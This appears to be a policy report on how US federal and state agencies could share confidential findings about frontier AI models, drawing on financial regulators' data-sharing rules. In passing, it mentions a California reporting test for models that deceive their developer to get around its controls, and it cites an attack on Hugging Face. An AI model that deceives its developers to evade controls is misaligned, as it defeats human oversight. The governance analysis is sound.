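METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it needs their cooperation to do this work. If it gave a company's secret to an agency and the agency leaked it, METR could lose access at every company. The Federal Reserve had a similar reason for caution when the OFR asked for the stress-test files.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could get the missing evidence to the government, though the evidence would first go to lawmakers and their staff rather than to an agency that specializes in testing AI.

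### Federal testing

The government also tests models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has voluntary agreements with developers to check models before release for risks involving hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models.

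CAISI has troubles that would make a developer or another agency hesitate to rely on it. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to an office of the White House. (It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

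Some critics worry that officials will change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more attention and money. It is too early to know who is right, but the end of publication already makes findings harder for other agencies to get. A bank supervisor who could once read a published report without anyone's permission now has to find out that a report exists and then ask for it.

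In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up TRAINS, a task force with other agencies, to test AI models for national security risks. Its first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included no financial regulator. Little public information exists about what the task force does now or whether its members may take test results back to their own departments.

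President Trump's Executive Order 14409 expanded other agencies' role in June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The government can examine a model for 30 days with the developer's permission, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

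NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes the conditions of this access, which cover confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These conditions could determine whether the Treasury may tell the Federal Reserve what a test found. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final, but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published the framework in September.

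The government has good reason to classify the tests, since a developer who saw them could train a model to pass. But it could publish the rules on who may receive the results without revealing anything about a test.

The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where AI companies, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a policy brief from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, notes that the order names community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities among the organizations it should help.

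A clearinghouse suits software flaws because telling the right people about a flaw lets them fix it. But it could become a very attractive target for hackers because it may hold details of many unrepaired flaws. Hackers broke into the Treasury as recently as 2024. The clearinghouse is not designed for the other kinds of finding, so a developer that discovered its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have no reason to report that there.

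### Reports to California and New York

Federal testing is voluntary, but two states require some reporting. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Normally every three months, the largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

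The California office or the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government without the developer's consent. It must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The clause that allows this sharing does not mention the quarterly summaries, so it is unclear whether the office could share them with a federal agency.

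SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, but that exemption does not apply to federal agencies. To withhold a report it received, a federal agency would need an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act, as it does for financial data. SB 53 also doesn't require recipients to match the California office's security, whereas section 153 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires agencies that receive data from the OFR to match the OFR's.

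The definition of an incident is also narrow. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported injuries from the attack on Hugging Face. The attack might still qualify under a separate test for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls and so materially increase catastrophic risk, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state, and the Federal Reserve may never see them. Narayan argues that New York could already share the reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators use.

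### One finding and six possible senders

Suppose that in early 2027, METR staff working inside an AI developer discover that an unreleased model can break into a program many banks use to send payments. Nobody has misused the model yet. The Federal Reserve would want to know, because it supervises some of those banks and runs payment systems, and six organizations might be able to tell it.

| Possible sender | Would it have the finding? | Could it tell the Federal Reserve? |
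|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes | Only what the developer lets it disclose |
| The developer | Yes, if METR tells it | Yes, but it has no general duty to |
| CAISI | If it tests the model and finds the same thing | It depends on agreements that are not public |
| The Treasury's clearinghouse | If the developer reports the flaw | Probably, but its rules are not public |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Perhaps in a quarterly summary | Unclear, because this is not an incident report |
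| New York's Department of Financial Services | Probably not, without an incident | Only if it receives a report |

Only the developer would certainly be free to speak, and it would have a reason to hesitate. A warning would help the banks, but it might also prompt the government to ask for a delay in releasing the model. The developer would most likely tell the company that makes the payment program, which has to write the fix. The Federal Reserve might hear only after the fix was ready, if it heard at all.

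A federal agency that had a sensitive finding about frontier AI could share it with the Federal Reserve unless a law forbade that. But no law requires the agency to ask who else needs the finding, whereas section 154 requires the OFR to provide the data that member agencies need. There is also no council like FSOC in which the agencies that test AI regularly meet with those that supervise banks.

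### The warning about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks understood the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that threats to the payment system had helped get Bessent's attention.

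Some of the banks could test their systems with the model, but the Federal Reserve couldn't. On July 15, 99 days after the meeting, Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told senators that he was still asking for access to Mythos and other advanced models. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said in the testimony, which had attracted little notice before CNBC found it. In June, Anthropic had extended access to more than 150 organizations in 15 countries, in addition to the original 50 or so.

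It is not clear who was responsible for the Federal Reserve's lack of access in April and May. Anthropic ran the program, and said in April that it was discussing the model with federal officials, including CAISI. Warsh said he had raised the matter with "authorities across the government", which suggests that other agencies had some influence over the decision. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also bad, but their dispute over two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, came too late to explain the lack of access. The government used export controls to make Anthropic disable those models in June, and lifted the controls later that month.

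In 2026 the Federal Reserve knew that Mythos could discover dangerous flaws, but it did not have the model and so could not use it to look for such flaws in its own software. The warning was enough for Powell to alert the banks, but Warsh told the Senate that the Federal Reserve also had to "patch any vulnerabilities that we have", which it could not fully do without the model. In 2008, by contrast, the New York Fed knew too little about AIG because the company's supervisors had not spoken to it.

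Limiting who can use such a model is reasonable because every new user could misuse it or let someone steal access to it, and the Federal Reserve's inspector general had found the Fed's security program ineffective in 2025. But this is a less convincing reason for delaying the Fed's access, given how many other organizations Anthropic admitted in June. The delay may have done little harm. CNBC did not report any attack on the Fed that access would have prevented, and companies such as Amazon and Google may have fixed flaws in software that the Fed also uses.

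The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and CNBC could not establish whether it had since obtained the model.

### What financial regulators have done about AI

FSOC discussed AI's effects on the financial system in mid-July, around the time of Warsh's testimony. The council's brief public summary of the discussion does not mention the Federal Reserve's lack of access. Bessent was well placed to raise it, since he chairs the council and runs the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse.

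FSOC's legal powers would help with only part of the problem. Under section 112(d), the Treasury could probably give FSOC what it learned from the clearinghouse even if another statute prohibited it, although doing so might break a promise to the company that supplied the information. CAISI and the National Security Agency are outside FSOC, so that permission does not cover them. An AI developer is not a financial company, so the OFR cannot order it to report or subpoena its test results.

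International regulators have concentrated on preparing for attacks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to global markets but can only advise. On August 28 he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, warning that frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", especially because so many firms depend on the same few technology providers (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He urged firms and authorities to fix flaws faster and to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch after an attack.

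Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. The regulators asked, among other things, whether banks used Chinese models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In November, Pringle (2026) reported in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* that the Federal Reserve was planning for outcomes ranging from an economic boom to attacks on critical infrastructure.

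Questioning banks has a practical advantage because examiners already have the authority to do it and their agencies have rules for protecting the answers as confidential supervisory information. But a bank can describe only how it uses a model and what it has seen the model do. It usually won't know what the developer found in its own tests or what METR had to leave out.

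## Rules for sharing AI findings among agencies, tested against the financial record

From January 2027, New York will receive confidential reports about frontier AI that officials elsewhere may also need. In September 2026 Narayan proposed that states share such reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Congress has written confidentiality rules for a platform that is probably the same one, so the states might not need a new law.

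Other proposals would send AI findings to a clearinghouse, an industry center or a new regulator. The recipient would have to decide which other agencies to tell and how those agencies must protect the information. Financial regulators have faced these decisions since 2010. Hardly anyone has applied their rules to AI findings, so the conclusions here about AI are inferences from the financial record.

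### A platform for licensing mortgage lenders

The Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS) best fits Narayan's description of the platform, though this is also an inference. State regulators use NMLS to license mortgage lenders, money transmitters and other nonbank financial companies. A subsidiary of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, runs both NMLS and a newer examination system, according to CSBS's *State Financial Regulators Launch Nationwide Technology Platform to Examine Fintechs*.

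Money services businesses, such as money transmitters, file confidential reports through NMLS, and every state regulator can see them. The public gets only totals that do not expose any one company, according to NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing*. CSBS's *Networked Supervision* describes how states contacted each other one at a time before they had shared systems.

The system's most attractive feature is its legal protection for records. Under the U.S. Code, confidentiality rules and legal privileges that applied to a record still apply after it enters the system. The same section, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Confidentiality of information*, exempts protected records from federal and state public records laws and, in most cases, from subpoenas in private lawsuits.

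New York cannot by itself keep an AI incident report confidential once a federal agency has it. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), these reports are exempt only from the state's own public records law. If the state emailed a report to the Federal Reserve, the Federal Reserve would need an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act to withhold it. A report sent through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS) might already be exempt.

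Congress wrote the protection for a system that licenses financial companies, so a court might not apply it to a report about an AI model. The protection also applies only if another law already makes the record confidential. New York's exemption may not meet that condition, because it lets officials withhold an incident report but does not clearly forbid them to release it.

### What the platform would leave unsolved

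A bigger problem is that the permitted recipients, as NMLS describes them, are state and federal officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. That includes state banking departments and the Federal Reserve, but apparently not CAISI, which tests models, or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps organizations fix software flaws. The platform could therefore connect New York to dozens of bank supervisors but not to California's Office of Emergency Services, which already collects the same kind of report but is not a financial regulator.

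The incident reports would also contain little information. New York requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. These details would be of little use to a thief or to a bank supervisor who needed to know which program to repair.

Some serious events will not produce a report. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities.

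Developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally could be more useful. New York is allowed to share those too, but California's law does not clearly permit it. New York must take reasonable precautions to limit access to authorized people, so it could not open the summaries to every state regulator the way NMLS does with money transmitters' reports. This problem looks solvable, because CSBS's examination system already has more than one level of access, according to CSBS's *SES Introduces New Capabilities for State Agencies*.

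More states may soon have reports to share. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and Illinois has since enacted its bill. Congress could make the proposal largely irrelevant by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would override the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois and create a federal reporting channel.

### Proposals for a central recipient

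*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a broader system two years earlier. Anyone who found evidence that a model had a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator, who would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. Some of the reporting could be mandatory. The Treasury's new clearinghouse does part of this job for software flaws, but the 2024 plan also covered other dangers, such as biological weapons.

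The White House's AI Action Plan calls for an information sharing and analysis center for AI, according to Mintz (2026). Such centers let companies in an industry warn each other about threats. The AI center would link CAISI to the Office of the National Cyber Director and spread warnings to critical infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) supports a similar center and suggests protecting companies' secrets by removing names, combining reports and limiting access.

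*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a different model from aviation, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots can admit mistakes to it more comfortably. Firms were more willing to give data to the OFR for much the same reason.

The Trump administration was considering the opposite approach in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal (2026). Findings that reached the SEC could then also reach FSOC under section 112(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, though this is an inference from the statute. But a developer might disclose less to a regulator that answers to an enforcement agency.

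Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American AI institutes should share some categories of information with their counterparts abroad, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. Sorting findings by content makes more sense than applying one rule to all of them, because AI findings differ from each other, and from bank data, in ways that change the risk of sharing them.

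### How AI findings differ from bank data

Data on financial positions become outdated, as the Treasury's ethics rules reflect. A method of training AI models, however, could stay valuable for years, though a competitor might discover it independently much sooner.

The risk of sharing a finding depends heavily on how long it stays dangerous. Suppose ten agencies hold a finding and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of leaking it. If the finding describes a software flaw that takes 24 days to fix everywhere, the chance of a leak before the fix is complete is about 1.3 percent. If it describes a training method that stays sensitive for three years, the chance of a leak in that time is about 45 percent.

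Unlike a bank's losses, a flaw also becomes less dangerous when defenders learn of it. That favors telling them quickly but not telling everyone, because many users install fixes late and attackers can exploit the flaw until they do.

Removing names hides the identity of hedge funds much better than that of AI developers, because only a few developers work at the frontier. Starting in 2028, New York must send state leaders a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. If that report described an unreleased model that attacked another company's platform, most readers could guess the developer.

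Secure multi-party computation would not solve this, because the result can reveal the inputs. Five developers could jointly calculate how many of their models can break into banking software without sharing their individual answers, but if the total were five, everyone would know that all five models can.

The government can also classify some AI findings, as it plans to do with its tests of models' hacking abilities, whereas bank examination reports are confidential but not normally classified. Reading a classified finding requires a security clearance and an approved location, and many state regulators and software engineers have neither. Classification can therefore keep a finding from the people who could act on it, unless someone also writes an unclassified version.

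### A duty to share, or only permission

Section 112(d) permits agencies to give FSOC their data but does not require it, whereas Congress ordered the SEC to share Form PF. The OFR seems to have obtained Form PF faster than the stress-test files. This is the best evidence from the financial record for requiring agencies to share, though it is only one dataset.

The state AI laws have the same weakness as section 112(d). A developer must report an incident to New York, but the state "may" pass the report on and is not required to. Developers' own promises are even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's statement that it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments about a model that posed a serious, unmitigated risk. The company scored 50 percent on that criterion because of language like this.

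New York's law has one firmer arrangement. The state may let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal one. Developers who do this must send each report to New York and the federal government at the same time, so neither government has to persuade the other to share it.

A good argument against a broad duty to share findings is that every agency might learn less. Much of what the government knows about frontier models comes from voluntary testing. Banks cannot refuse an examination, but a developer that expected CAISI to send its results to ten other agencies could stop submitting models.

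The financial record suggests a narrower duty, under which an agency with an important finding would only have to tell the others that the finding exists and what kind of system it concerns. The others could then ask for more. FSOC's data inventory does something similar for datasets. Even a notice can be sensitive, because a hacker who read "new flaw in payment software" would know where to look.

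Agencies could also say in advance which findings they want. If the Federal Reserve had a standing request at CAISI for any finding that affects payments, CAISI's staff would know to send those findings there, even if they did not understand banking well enough to think of it. Standing requests would miss unfamiliar dangers, so they should supplement the notices, not replace them.

### Who may refuse onward sharing

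Originator control probably made the Federal Reserve more willing to share the stress-test files, but it also required a new request for every further recipient.

A veto over sharing is harder to defend when a developer holds it than when the Federal Reserve does. The Federal Reserve must answer to Congress if it withholds something important, while a developer has a commercial reason to withhold a finding that could delay a product. Under New York's law, the state office may consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before it shares a report, but it does not need the developer's consent.

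FSOC as a whole decides whether the OFR's data can be shared further, but the agencies that handle AI findings have no such council. They could give a finding's originator 48 hours to object, treat silence as consent and name an official who can override an objection in an emergency. No financial agency appears to have tried this, but a deadline would have forced the Federal Reserve and the OFR to state their disagreements early.

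### Security, logs and later jobs

The Dodd-Frank Act and the 2011 MOU both base security requirements on a particular agency's existing practices. AI findings need the same minimum security whoever sends them, and labels that mean the same thing everywhere. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* points to a proposed common standard for developers' reports on internal use that would satisfy California, New York and European rules. The standard would make reports easier to compare, but agencies would still have to agree on how to protect them.

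A strict minimum security standard could exclude state regulators and other small agencies, which may be the ones that need a warning. Agencies can reduce this problem by labeling each part of a finding separately. A state banking department could then receive the name of a vulnerable program through an ordinary secure system, while the working attack stays on a computer few people can use.

Recipients should also have to disclose their own breaches quickly. A binding rule gives banks 36 hours to tell regulators about a serious breach. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) reports that regulators have promised to tell banks within 72 hours when the banks' data is breached, but in a memo that nobody can enforce. A developer would want a firmer commitment, since thieves could immediately use stolen details of a software flaw.

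Access logs cost little and help an agency trace a leak, but someone has to read them promptly, as the FDIC learned from incidents involving departing employees.

Limits on later employment are harder to set. The OFR's one-year bar suits data on financial positions, which goes out of date, but it may be too short to protect a training method. A much longer bar would discourage experts from joining the government, because the few frontier developers are their obvious next employers.

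*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* suggests that developers lend research and safety staff to committees that write audit rules. These staff could contribute a lot of knowledge, but they should not see competitors' secrets before they return to their employers. The best part of the OFR's rule to copy is its focus on what a person has seen, which would let someone who reads only summaries change jobs freely.

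### One place to read, or a summary to send

The OFR's shared workspace, JADE, closed after two years and offers little evidence on whether agencies would trust one with their most sensitive records.

For AI findings, the most secure workspace may be the developer's own. A few government specialists could work there, as outside evaluators already do, and read the most dangerous material without taking copies. This arrangement is too slow for a software flaw that engineers need to fix the same day. It also lets the company cut off access, so the agreement should require the company to notify the agency and give a reason if it does.

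A derived product, such as a summary, can be shared much more widely than the material it is drawn from. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* describes two letters about cyberattacks that use frontier AI, which the department sent to the firms it regulates in May 2026. Agencies can safely send general advice like this to thousands of people, but a bank cannot learn from it which program to repair.

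As a compromise, state examiners in 2020 shared examination reports and companies' responses with other states through CSBS's system, but not the companies' own documents, according to Mortgage Banker Magazine (2020). Regulators in other states could read the examiners' conclusions and ask them about those conclusions.

A summary alone would not always be enough for AI findings. The evidence may have several plausible interpretations, as much of METR's redacted evidence did, so a summary could hide a mistake or a reasonable disagreement. The summary should name someone who can answer questions, and at least one specialist outside the agency that wrote it should have access to the evidence.

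### Emergencies and closures

FSOC could put off a crisis plan in 2012 because it had no high-impact data yet, but agencies that handle AI findings cannot justify a delay the same way. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research institute LawAI called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

The plan could be short, but it should specify who calls whom at night, which secure channel they use, who may release a warning without the originator's consent, and how to reach state officials. New York's law, for example, gives a developer 24 hours to report an imminent danger to an "appropriate" authority. Without a named contact, its staff could spend several of those hours deciding which authority that is.

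Agencies should also decide who will take over their records if they are cut back or closed. The cuts at the OFR showed how quickly an office can shrink, and CAISI looks no more secure. An agreement to share AI findings should name the next custodian and specify which records the agency will return to the developer and which it will ask the National Archives for permission to destroy. NMLS has an advantage because state regulators run it through their association, and a new administration in Washington cannot close it.

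### The case for a small circle

An agency that holds back a finding can still share it later, but it cannot undo a leak. If the leaked finding describes a training method, no later fix will help. The breaches at four financial agencies are a strong reason not to assume that the next recipient will be safer.

A leak could also prevent further findings. After the OCC was breached, some banks stopped sending it files electronically, although the law requires them to cooperate with their examiners. AI developers mostly cooperate by choice, so they could withdraw from testing, and the government would then miss dangers it could previously have seen.

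Most agencies also do not need the most dangerous details. A bank supervisor can tell banks to install a fix without having a working attack. If the software company and a few specialists can remove the danger within weeks, telling another 20 offices adds risk and may not speed up the fix.

### The case for wide access

Nobody knows beforehand which agency will need a finding, as the case of AIG showed. If agencies share findings only within a small group, its members will understand the danger they are looking for but will tend to miss other dangers.

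Officials also notice leaks more easily than failures to share information. A leak produces headlines and an investigation, but an agency that never hears about a danger does not know it has anything to complain about, and it is hard to prove afterwards that a warning would have helped. Even well-meaning officials therefore have a reason to keep too much secret.

A small group with access to the findings can also be wrong or under pressure, as critics fear CAISI will be. If several agencies can read the evidence, one of them can object. The Federal Reserve's long wait for access to Mythos shows that even an important agency can be left out.

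These positions conflict less if agencies separate a warning from the instructions for causing harm, because they can then share the warning widely and limit the instructions to a few people. This is an inference, and it fails when nobody can judge the warning without the instructions, as may be true of METR's redacted evidence. In that case the positions do conflict, and the best compromise is probably to let one specialist from each affected agency read the evidence without copying it.

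### One finding, three recipients

In the earlier example, METR staff discover that an unreleased model can break into a program many banks use to send payments. Their file describes the flaw, the attack the model wrote, the instructions and tools that led it to write the attack, and some details of how the developer trained the model.

Suppose also that the agencies have adopted the rules that the financial record supports best. The developer agrees to report the finding and calls the software company and CISA the same day. CISA notifies the other agencies, including the Federal Reserve because it has a standing request about payments. The division of the file below is an inference from the financial record, not an existing procedure.

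| Recipient | What it receives | In what form | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (bank regulator) | The program and versions affected, how serious the flaw is, temporary protections and the expected date of the fix | A written warning, with a named contact at CISA | The attack, the instructions given to the model and the training details |
| CISA (cybersecurity agency) | The flaw and enough of the attack to check that the fix works | A technical file on a restricted system, with a log | The instructions given to the model and the training details |
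| CAISI (testing body) | The instructions, tools, settings and results it needs to repeat the test | Access at the developer's office, without copies | The list of banks that use the program and, normally, the training details |

The Federal Reserve then asks its examiners which banks use the program and learns that one large bank cannot install the fix for a month because an older system depends on the current version. It tells CISA, and the software company writes a temporary repair for that bank. No single agency would have known about both the technical problem and the banks using the program.

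If the Federal Reserve told a dozen banks everything in the warning, hundreds of people could soon know which program was vulnerable. Instead, it could first tell each bank's security chief to restrict connections to the program, then give the full reason when the fix was ready. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises some of the same banks, should get the warning at the same time.

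Suppose the fix takes 14 days to write and the banks need another 10 to install it. After those 24 days, CISA can remove the restrictions on most of its file, but CAISI cannot do the same, because the model might find another flaw and the instructions would still help an attacker. If CAISI classified its results, it would also have to write an unclassified version for the Federal Reserve on the first day, without waiting for the fix.

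The first step is the weakest, because no state law is likely to make the developer report a flaw that nobody has exploited. Sharing rules cannot help until an agency has the finding. A law requiring developers to report serious unfixed flaws in critical software, even before they cause harm, would close that gap.
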